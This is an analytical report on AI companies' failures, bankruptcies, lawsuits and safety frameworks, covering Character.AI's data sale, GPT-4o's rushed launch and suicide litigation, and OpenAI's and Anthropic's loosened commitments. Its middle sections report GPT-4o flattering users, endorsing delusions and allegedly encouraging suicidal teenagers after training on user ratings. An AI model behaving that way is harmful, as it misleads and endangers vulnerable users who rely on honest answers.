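Character.AI's platform and AI models went to a company called Smirks and Pangs. It bid more than $32 million in total, including $24.7 million in cash, according to *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026). *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that someone registered the company in Delaware one day before Character.AI chose it as an opening bidder, and that its backer later turned out to be a New York investment firm.

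The Character.AI sale originally covered the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had discussed suicide or eating disorders with characters posing as therapists. The company's privacy policy had said, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft contract included none of the nine conditions the states wanted on any sale. In November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the sale, saying that the buyer wouldn't have to honour the old privacy policy or requests to delete data.

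Their objections may have had some effect. The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), its announcement of the winning bid, that no accounts or data of users under 18 would go to the buyer. Adults' chats would move with the platform so that adults could keep using them. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8.

Leaving the minors' chats out of the sale doesn't remove them from the models. Jones (2026) points out in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the company trained its models on users' conversations, and that people can sometimes recover personal information from a trained model. The states had asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data. They cited earlier cases in which the FTC made companies destroy such models, including one that a weight-loss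 company had built with children's data.

### xAI inside SpaceX

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026. xAI was spending far more than it earned, and SpaceX could support it with income from rockets and satellite internet. Users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, saw little immediate change.

The exits compare as follows:

| Company | Users | Data and models | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
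| Builder.ai | Had to move their apps | Little AI to sell | Most lost their jobs |
| Humane | Devices stopped working | HP bought the software; Humane deleted user data | Most got offers from HP |
| Inflection | Chatbot continued, with limits | Microsoft got a licence; Inflection kept the models | Nearly all joined Microsoft |
| Character.AI | App continued during bankruptcy | Google and Disney got licences; models and adults' chats due to go to the new owner | Founders joined Google; others later joined Disney |
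| xAI | Chatbot continued | Moved to SpaceX with the company | Several founders and engineers left |

Companies rarely disclose what happens to their safety staff. Shortly after xAI merged with SpaceX, former xAI employees told The Verge that safety work at the company was dead. They described a problem that began before the merger, so the merger didn't cause it. A rich parent company could afford to fix the problem, but it could also keep an unsafe product on sale long after an independent company would have run out of money.

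### Where the talent and the ideas went

Defenders of messy competition expect that when companies fail, their people and ideas will be put to better use. Most people in these cases did find new work quickly, but usually at a much larger company. Amazon took the founders and about two thirds of the staff of another start-up, Adept. In December 2025 Nvidia spent $20 billion on a licence from the chip start-up Groq and on hiring its top people. *Reverse Acqui-Hires and the Quiet Consolidation of Big Tech* (Shannon, 2026) calls what was left a "legally independent husk".

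The largest companies can't always keep the people they acquire through deals. Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after the $2.7 billion deal, as Reuters reported in *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), David Silver, one of the first employees of Google's AI lab DeepMind, left to found a start-up, while other researchers went to DeepMind's main rivals. Investors also reinvest the money they recover. If regulators banned licensing-and-hiring deals, investors would have one less way to recover money from a struggling challenger and might fund fewer challengers.

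In 2025 Anthropic cut off the coding start-up Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy it. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) treats this as an abuse of a supplier's power. The OpenAI deal collapsed, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company. The product and most of the staff thus stayed outside the largest companies. Ramzanali and Wheeler also worried that SpaceX would buy Cursor, a coding tool that let users choose among many companies' models, and then favour its own models. SpaceX later bought Cursor and renamed it Grok Build.

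On balance, these exits seem to concentrate talent and assets in a few companies more than they spread them across the market. Talent moves mostly among the few employers that can pay for it. Even small start-ups' code and workplace data can end up with the labs, because firms that help start-ups close have begun selling this material to AI companies.

The safest products don't necessarily survive either. Ollie, a family assistant that promoted its privacy protections, closed in November 2026 because it couldn't grow fast enough against rival assistants to raise more money, according to *AI Assistant Shutdown Closes Ollie's $7.5M Family App* (Chen, 2026). It closed responsibly, with instructions for exporting data and refunds for unused months. One small app proves little, but Frazier's argument that buyers will reward safer AI depends on companies like Ollie lasting long enough for buyers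 to find them.

### When a company has nothing left to lose

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it couldn't pay the damages a court might award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed such companies' weak incentive to take care.

Debt makes the problem worse. Suppose an AI company has $20 million left and owes its lenders $30 million. If it closes now, the lenders get $20 million and the owners get nothing. It could instead release a barely tested product, with a 30 percent chance of making the company worth $60 million and a 70 percent chance of leaving it worthless. The gamble is worth $18 million on average, which is less than the $20 million left if the company closes. But the owners would keep $30 million if it succeeded, so on average they gain $9 million and the lenders lose $11 million.

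If the product also has an independent 10 percent chance of doing $200 million of harm to strangers, the expected harm is $20 million. But even if victims take everything the company has, the owners' expected gain falls only to about $8 million, so the threat of a lawsuit barely affects the decision.

There is no well-documented case of an AI company making this gamble with a model release. Character.AI, the most obvious candidate, did the opposite in one respect. In 2025, while losing millions of dollars a month, it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, as Giella recounts in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. It was under heavy legal pressure, but it also still hoped to survive, and a company that needs new investors has to protect its reputation.

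The theory fits the bankruptcy better. A company about to disappear loses little by breaking a promise, and its managers have to raise as much money as they can for its creditors. Chats that users had shared under a promise of privacy became an asset for sale. The company says it is not selling user data to a data buyer, because the new owner will keep running the service.

Victims would also have had trouble collecting a large judgment. The $44.7 million in cash from the two sales would have covered at most 9 percent of a $500 million award, before lawyers and any secured lenders took their share. The families who sued over Character.AI's chatbots could at least sue Google as well, because of its close ties to the company.

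American bankruptcy law protects privacy to some extent. An official can appoint an ombudsman to advise the court when a sale would break a company's privacy promises, and did so in this case 13 days before the auction. No equivalent official examines whether a buyer can operate an AI model safely. That gap matters more for a frontier lab, whose creditors would want to sell its model weights to the highest bidder. The government can block a foreign buyer on national security grounds, but a careless American buyer would face fewer obstacles.

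### If several labs failed together

If a single lab failed, its customers would still have other suppliers. The danger is greater if one failure causes others, which the labs' contracts for computing power make possible. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Oracle had agreed to supply about $300 billion of that computing and was borrowing heavily to build the data centres. Anthropic must also pay much of what it has committed, even if it has no new model ready to sell. A lab in that position has a strong reason not to delay a release for more tests.

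Suppose a data-centre company owns $100 billion of equipment, owes $80 billion and rents a third of its capacity to each of three labs. If a lab fails, the company can re-let that lab's share only at half the rent. If the equipment's value is proportional to the total rent, one failure reduces it to about $83 billion, which still covers the debt. Two failures reduce it to about $67 billion, and the lenders stand to lose about $13 billion. They may then refuse to finance other data centres, including those the surviving lab needs.

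Some labs have direct financial ties to their competitors. Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing power, which helps support Grok, a competitor to Claude, and Google would lose an investment and a large customer if Anthropic failed. A slump in demand for AI would hurt all the labs at once, and several might then be tempted to make risky releases just as they were cutting their safety teams.

The public argument about rescuing AI companies began in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government "backstop" could make it cheaper to borrow for chips. She soon withdrew the word. Altman wrote that OpenAI didn't want government guarantees for its data centres and that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier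 companies and that if one fails, "others will take its place."

Sacks's argument sums up the case for messy competition, and it works if AI companies fail independently of one another. If their failures are linked, a government might have to choose, as it did with banks in 2008, between paying for private mistakes and letting the damage spread. Expecting a rescue would also encourage recklessness, because lenders who count on the government have less reason to charge risky labs higher interest.

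A government could refuse to rescue a lab's shareholders and still prepare for the lab's failure. Large American banks must give regulators a plan for how they could be wound down in an orderly way if they failed. Frontier labs don't have to do this, but such a plan could settle in advance who would guard the model weights, keep essential services running and pay the safety staff while a court looked for a buyer.

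## The GPT-4o release and the lawsuits against AI companies

A company close to bankruptcy has little to lose from a lawsuit. OpenAI can afford to pay what a court is likely to award a family, so the cases against it are a better test of whether liability makes AI companies more careful. Many of these cases concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI rushed out in May 2024 and kept in ChatGPT until February 2026.

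### One day before Google's event

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. The model could hold a spoken conversation, cost developers half as much as its predecessor, and soon became available to free ChatGPT users. The next day, Google opened its annual developers' conference, where it showed its newest Gemini models.

OpenAI had recently adopted a safety framework, a lab's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. A representative of the team responsible for the GPT-4o tests told the Washington Post, in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted, that a single week had been enough to complete them but that the timing had been "squeezed". A company spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been "stressful" for employees, according to Futurism's *We basically failed at the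 process*.

Three of the newspaper's other sources were harsher, saying the safety team was under pressure to meet a launch date set by the leadership, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. OpenAI had invited staff to the launch party before testing began. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the company's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned within days of the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

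The parents of Adam Raine, who sued OpenAI in August 2025, allege that its chief executive, Sam Altman, learned of Google's plans and moved the GPT-4o launch forward to beat Google by a day. The dates fit this account, but it remains unproven.

Reports of short testing continued in April 2025, when people who had tested OpenAI's models said they had less than a week to test o3, compared with six months for GPT-4 (TechBriefly, 2025). One called the change "reckless". The article attributes the rush to OpenAI's wish to stay ahead of competitors, including open-weight ones such as DeepSeek. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made the work faster.

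The most informative comparison would be of one company's testing under weak and then strong competition, and comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4o comes close to that. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT started the race for chatbot users. Testers found some of GPT-4's worrying abilities only after two months, so a one-week test would probably have missed them. But the figures for testing time come mostly from unnamed people and don't all measure the same thing. Some testers had six months with GPT-4, while GPT-4o's one week covered a single set of in-house tests. GPT-4o was also not much more capable than the model it replaced, so there was less to discover.

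The tests that OpenAI squeezed into a week were for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The lawsuits are mostly about what the chatbot told lonely, deluded or suicidal people over weeks of conversation, and six months of the same tests might not have revealed this problem.

### The update that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. It praised bad business plans and endorsed people's delusions. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

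OpenAI explained the failure in unusual detail. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Routine tests and a trial with a small group of users gave good results. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and relied on the good results, a decision it later called wrong.

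The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT flatter users to draw them into longer conversations, which supply training data and sell subscriptions. One of its examples is Allan Brooks, who came to believe that he had made a mathematical discovery that broke modern cryptography. A former OpenAI safety researcher found that ChatGPT had agreed with him in 86 percent of its messages and flattered him in 91 percent. The state will have to prove intent, but OpenAI has already conceded that it trained the model on what people liked, and many customers like a chatbot that agrees with them.

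In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. So many people complained that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. A monopolist could have ignored the complaints, but OpenAI had a reason to give in because its users could switch to a rival's app.

The April withdrawal also shows how fast an AI company can fix a problem that everyone can see. OpenAI changed the model for all its users at once, within days and without a lawsuit. The families' complaints, by contrast, concerned private conversations that nobody else was looking at.

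### The families' cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. His parents say the chatbot encouraged him and drew him away from his family. They also say OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but didn't end them. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would put OpenAI's rush to win the AI race on trial.

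OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in its answer to the lawsuit that the chatbot had directed Raine more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. The company also argued that he had misused the product. Raine died two weeks before the April 25 update, so that update, the best-documented failure in GPT-4o's history, can't have been the cause. His parents point to earlier decisions, and have since alleged that OpenAI relaxed its instructions on self-harm in May 2024 and again in February 2025.

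The mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida had filed a similar suit against Character.AI in October 2024. The judge let most of her claims proceed and refused, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) noted the ruling on the day the Raines sued. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlement spared the families a trial, but it meant no jury decided whether the product was defective.

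California's courts are now handling many of the OpenAI cases together. There were twelve in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December, Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco had 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

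A central dispute in those cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can owe damages even if it was careful, whereas someone harmed by a service usually has to prove the provider was careless. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service. If it wins that point, the families will need evidence of how it made its decisions, and the hurried testing will matter more.

A federal judge also let a suit over a murder-suicide go ahead in April 2026. The ruling is weak evidence about who was to blame, because OpenAI had argued that the family already had a parallel case in state court (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

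### Nine states sue

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The suit accuses the company of deceptive trade practices and creating a public nuisance, and it names Altman personally. Personal liability would affect an executive even if the company treated damages as an ordinary expense.

Eight more states filed separate suits on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, feeds delusions and coaches people to harm themselves or others, while OpenAI tells the public it is safe. OpenAI replied that it already has protections for children and wants rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Both sets of suits are at an early stage. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT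 Harms Teens* (2026) reports that a group of 42 states, led by New York, is investigating the company.

The states chose consumer protection law, so they don't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. A state can win penalties by showing that a company called its product safe when it knew otherwise. New Mexico used this approach against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. A jury imposed $375 million in penalties, and a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief. Meta said it would appeal.

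One drawback of this kind of law is that a company can stop deceiving people by promising less, without making its product safer. The law may also discourage companies from writing down their concerns. Florida accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings, and a lab that expects its test results to be used in court may choose not to run the tests.

### How a lawsuit should lead to a safer product

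In theory, liability gives companies a reason to invest in safety again. When someone proves that a company's product harmed them, the company pays damages or a settlement, and insurers then charge more to companies that seem likely to pay again. Suppose a lab pays $50 million a year for insurance but would pay $30 million if it checked users' ages. The check would save the lab $20 million a year in premiums, even if no customer's child ever sued. Competitors with the same insurer face the same choice, so a lab that adds the check isn't at a disadvantage.

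The actual record skips most of this chain. Companies have usually announced safeguards soon after somebody sued, long before any court ruled.

| Case | Harm | Lawsuit | Safeguards | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, first family | February 2024 | October 2024 | Suicide-prevention notices, October 2024; no open-ended chats for minors, November 2025 | Settlement, January 2026 |
| OpenAI, Raine family | April 2025 | August 2025 | Parental controls, September 2025 | None known by December 2026 |
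| Meta, group of states | Internal research became public in September 2021 | October 2023 | Restricted accounts for teenagers, September 2024; time limits agreed in August 2026 | Settlement, August 2026 |

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations and promised to improve them. It introduced parental controls about a month later, five and a half months after Adam Raine's death. In August 2026, two months after Florida sued, it released ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter protections.

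The timing suggests that lawsuits work largely through publicity and the fear of what may follow, but it doesn't show that the lawsuits were the only cause. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and bereaved parents testified to the Senate. OpenAI must also have started work on some of these features before the Raines sued, because they take more than a month to build.

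New safeguards can also be weak. The Florida Attorney General complains that OpenAI's parental controls do nothing unless a family links its accounts, and that even then parents receive alerts only in "limited situations". Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, seven months after OpenAI introduced the controls. His family alleges that ChatGPT had romanticized death in its conversations with him. If that is true, the first round of changes didn't fix the underlying problem.

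Insurance has done even less. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. It also reported that insurers were reluctant to offer more. An insurer that knows how often a product causes harm can reward safer designs with lower premiums. Without any idea of that rate, insurers will exclude AI from their policies, and premiums then give labs no incentive to make their products safer.

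Investors may be taking over part of the insurers' role. Fortune (2026) reported that a group of states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026, as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company doing so has to tell buyers about its legal risks, and if those risks lower the share price, it immediately raises less money.

### How long the remedy takes

The first Character.AI family reached a settlement almost two years after the death. The social-media cases took longer. The states sued Meta in October 2023 and settled on August 26, 2026, nearly five years after the company's own research on teenagers became public. Private cases were no faster. The lead case in the California group has a 2022 case number, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, and a Los Angeles jury did not find Meta and YouTube liable for negligent design until 2026.

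Courts can act quickly when the danger is specific and the remedy is small. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes a case in which a woman asked a California judge to keep her ex-boyfriend off ChatGPT. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued, and within days the judge ordered that it stay blocked. It is much harder to get a judge to order the redesign of a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

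A delay of a few years needn't ruin the incentive. For a company that discounts the future at 10 percent a year, a $1 billion judgment in three years is equivalent to paying about $750 million today. The larger problem is that AI changes faster than courts can decide cases. A California court grouped the GPT-4o cases together in February 2026, the same month OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. By the time a jury decides whether GPT-4o was defective, engineers will be working on models with different faults.

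Meta's settlement is a guide to what the states might win from OpenAI. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift, and no longer see like counts (ABC7 New York, *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial*, 2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing and will pay up to $18 billion over ten years. That averages at most $1.8 billion a year, or 0.9 percent of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion, and its shares rose about 1 percent on the day (The Malta Independent, *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*, 2026). Cobb (2026), in *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement*, mentions an estimate that Meta could have faced $1.4 trillion in damages. Investors had presumably feared a worse outcome.

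Meta pays the full settlement amount only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims* (2026). A company that limits teenagers to two hours a day may send them to a competitor's app, so it will pay more for an agreement that binds everyone. OpenAI's call for industry-wide rules makes sense for the same reason, though it is also convenient for OpenAI while it is fighting nine states.

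### Where liability stops working

Proving that a chatbot caused a death will often be difficult. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would die whatever a chatbot told them, and others may be alive because it sent them to a crisis line. A death after a conversation with ChatGPT therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT caused it. Families do have one advantage over those who sued social-media companies, because they have a written record of the full conversation.

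It is even harder to hold AI companies liable for crimes against third parties. After a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, one victim's widow sued OpenAI because he had asked ChatGPT about guns and when the student union was busiest. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's defence that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If courts accept this defence, the harm from such crimes will remain an externality.

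Contracts can also keep cases away from a jury. OpenAI's standard terms send most disputes with American users to private arbitration and cap its liability at $100 or what the user paid over a year, whichever is more. One mother told the Senate in September 2025 that Character.AI had tried to hold her to a similar $100 limit. These clauses generally can't bind a state or a person who never accepted them, and courts often let minors cancel contracts. The clauses protect companies most against adult customers, who are also best placed to notice when a product goes wrong.

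Legislators could go further and grant immunity. Since 1996, American law has protected websites from most liability for what their users post, but courts haven't settled whether any of that protection covers text that a company's own model writes. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed protecting developers from liability when professionals such as doctors rely on their models, provided the developers publish details of those models. Such a law could make companies more open about safety, but it would remove their reason to act on what they disclose.

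Suing after the harm is done doesn't work for a catastrophe, because no lab could pay for the damage. Somebody would have to sue beforehand, and the lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* are pessimistic about that. American federal courts normally require an injury that has happened or is about to happen, and a forecast of human extinction doesn't meet that requirement. The eight states are trying something similar anyway. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of them want to restrict self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values. It would be surprising if a state judge granted this under a law against misleading advertising.

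### What lawsuits cost innovators

Labs also face lawsuits that have little to do with safety. The most expensive so far came from authors whose books Anthropic had used. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training an AI model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, so Anthropic didn't need permission for it. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries, and the judge ruled that it could be tried for that. In September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The law allows up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so a trial could in principle have cost the company $72 billion.

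The sum was nearly four months' revenue for Anthropic at the time, but would be about eight days' worth at its rate of sales in the third quarter of 2026. Paying it would have bankrupted most start-ups. *AI Has an Uber Problem* (O'Reilly, 2024) had already quoted a warning that copyright settlements by OpenAI would price out smaller companies and open-source projects.

The ruling burdens small companies less than the settlement does. Anthropic paid to settle the piracy claims, but the ruling left it free to train on books it had bought. At $20 a copy, buying the same 480,000 books would cost under $10 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But in the same week as the ruling, another federal judge suggested that training on copyrighted books would often be illegal, because AI-written books could flood the market. If higher courts take that view, every lab will need licences from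 publishers, and the largest labs will find them easiest to buy.

Legal fees alone can put a small company out of business. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that built an AI tool for legal research, shut down in early 2021 because it couldn't afford to keep fighting a copyright suit by Thomson Reuters. The court ruled against Ross on the main question only in 2025, when even a win would have come too late to save the company.

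Rivals also sue each other. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started xAI, accused OpenAI of fraud for abandoning its promise to remain a nonprofit. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers indicated that a jury should decide what Altman had promised him (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says*, 2026). The jury found in May that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. By then OpenAI had completed its restructuring, and it continued preparing to sell shares.

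xAI had no more success with a claim that OpenAI had taken its trade secrets by hiring its staff. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, the judge found no plausible allegation that OpenAI had knowingly obtained or used confidential information. That outcome probably helps innovation, because engineers can take their skills to a competitor without bringing a lawsuit with them.

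A lab with ten employees could not have paid lawyers for years to defeat Musk, as OpenAI did. Disputes of this kind therefore tend to favour large firms even when the courts decide them correctly. But the trial was also useful in a way Musk may not have intended, because it made public the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, including his doubts about staying a nonprofit. The Florida Attorney General quoted from the diary a few weeks later.

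## Safety commitments under pressure from rivals

Because lawsuits offer little protection against a catastrophe, much depends on the labs' own promises to hold back dangerous models. Such a promise is easy to keep until a lab has a dangerous model, and hardest to keep when a rival is about to sell a similar one. OpenAI and Anthropic both address that situation in their safety frameworks.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

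OpenAI published its first safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The company rated each model's dangerous abilities on a four-level scale and promised to release only models that scored "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. The promise didn't depend on what other companies did.

In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework. If another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI's reason, given in the framework itself, is that a careless rival would raise the danger to the whole world, so OpenAI's own safeguards could do less to reduce it.

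OpenAI also set itself conditions. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, publicly announce any change, and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. To avoid a race to the bottom, it must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". This last condition stops labs from undercutting one another without limit, but it lets the least careful lab determine the minimum level of protection for everyone else.

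The reasoning also goes wrong if every lab uses it. Suppose five labs each add 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe if they lack strong safeguards, and half a point if they have them. If all five are careful, the total is 2.5 points. If one drops its safeguards, the total is 4, and each of the others can argue that dropping its own would add only a modest 1.5 points to an existing danger. If all four do the same, the total is 10. A strict reading of OpenAI's condition about overall risk would rule this out, but OpenAI decides for itself what counts as a meaningful increase.

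Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the new clause and also objected that OpenAI no longer required tests of whether a model could spread disinformation. OpenAI replied that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that it would address the problem through its usage policies. The new framework was stricter in other respects. It added self-improving AI to the list of tracked dangers, and OpenAI promised to halt development of a model that reached the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

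### Anthropic's promise to pause

The version of Anthropic's safety framework in force from May 2025, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), required stronger safeguards once a model reached a given level of ability. If Anthropic couldn't protect such a model well enough, it would take the model out of use or, in the extreme case, delete its weights. It would also pause training equally capable models until its security was good enough.

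A footnote to this promise already contained an exception much like OpenAI's, though people often remember the promise as unconditional. If a rival passed one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because doing so would add little to the risk. If it did, it would also admit how dangerous the situation was and press the US government to regulate.

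Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, rewritten in February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix lists when the company will still delay a highly capable model, meaning one that could produce two years of AI progress, at the recent pace, in one year.

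| Situation | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while the lead lasts |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause, as above | Match or exceed the rivals' safeguards, and delay if necessary |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic used the footnote | No promise to delay |

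The last row matches the two-lab example, where one lab skips its tests and the other has to decide whether to follow. The first row resembles the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, whose lead limits how much safety it can maintain. Anthropic says it will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. The federal government had done little about AI safety. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since researchers at RAND, a policy institute, had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model's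 weights against the most capable states.

Competition was central to the argument. Anthropic wrote in the policy that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Rogelberg (2026) reported in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in a podcast that month that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure".

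This is the clearest evidence so far for the critics of competition, because Anthropic weakened a published commitment and gave its rivals' behaviour as a reason. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It loosened the promise before any particular rival had forced it to choose.

The safeguards on existing models did not get weaker. Anthropic promised to keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as before, and it took on new duties, including a public report on its models' risks every three to six months. The old rule also had a flaw unrelated to competition. It required a lab to stop when it found a dangerous ability, which gave the lab a reason not to find one.

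The old policy had encouraged some of the imitation that defenders of competition hope for. Within months of its first version in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. California, New York and the European Union later began requiring developers to publish such documents, though a company can still rewrite what it has published. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May 2026 to show how it meets the Californian and European rules.

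Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders consider the commitment broken, and that some now think no lab's safety promises are worth anything. He thinks that blaming the change on competition is oversimplified but not wrong. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause development whenever it thinks fit. That freedom is worth less than a promise, because a rival deciding whether to slow down can't tell from it what Anthropic will do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still included the appendix on competitors in July 2026.

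### Refusing the Pentagon

In the same week that it loosened its promise to pause, Anthropic kept another promise by refusing to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

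Anthropic's contract had been worth up to $200 million, or about 1.4 percent of its annualized revenue that month, which was roughly $14 billion. The label was the bigger threat, because companies that work for the military might also have to stop using Claude.

Anthropic lost more than its refusal achieved if OpenAI took the work on looser terms. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics told Axios that OpenAI's agreement leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. One firm's refusal protects third parties only if no comparable rival will do the work instead, and that is less likely when there are more rivals.

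But customers noticed, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart within days. The simple theory of externalities, in which buyers don't care about harm to other people, doesn't easily explain this. Some of the new users presumably worried about being watched themselves, but few are likely to have expected an autonomous weapon to target them.

Safety decisions don't all bring the same reward. Anthropic's public fight with the Pentagon was front-page news and easy to understand, and people could show support by downloading a free app. Few people would download an app because its maker spent another month testing for biological risks. Refusing the Pentagon also lost Anthropic a customer but didn't slow its research, whereas pausing training would have put its place at the frontier at risk. That may be why it could keep one promise and loosen the other in the same week.

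### Keeping Mythos off the market

Six weeks after the policy change, on April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to put it on general sale. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that make or maintain important software, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could fix the flaws before attackers had similar tools. It also offered them up to $100 million of free use.

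Many customers would have paid for Mythos, and most of the harm from misuse would have fallen on people who weren't Anthropic's customers. The policy didn't require the decision, because its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. So Anthropic voluntarily gave up sales to protect outsiders.

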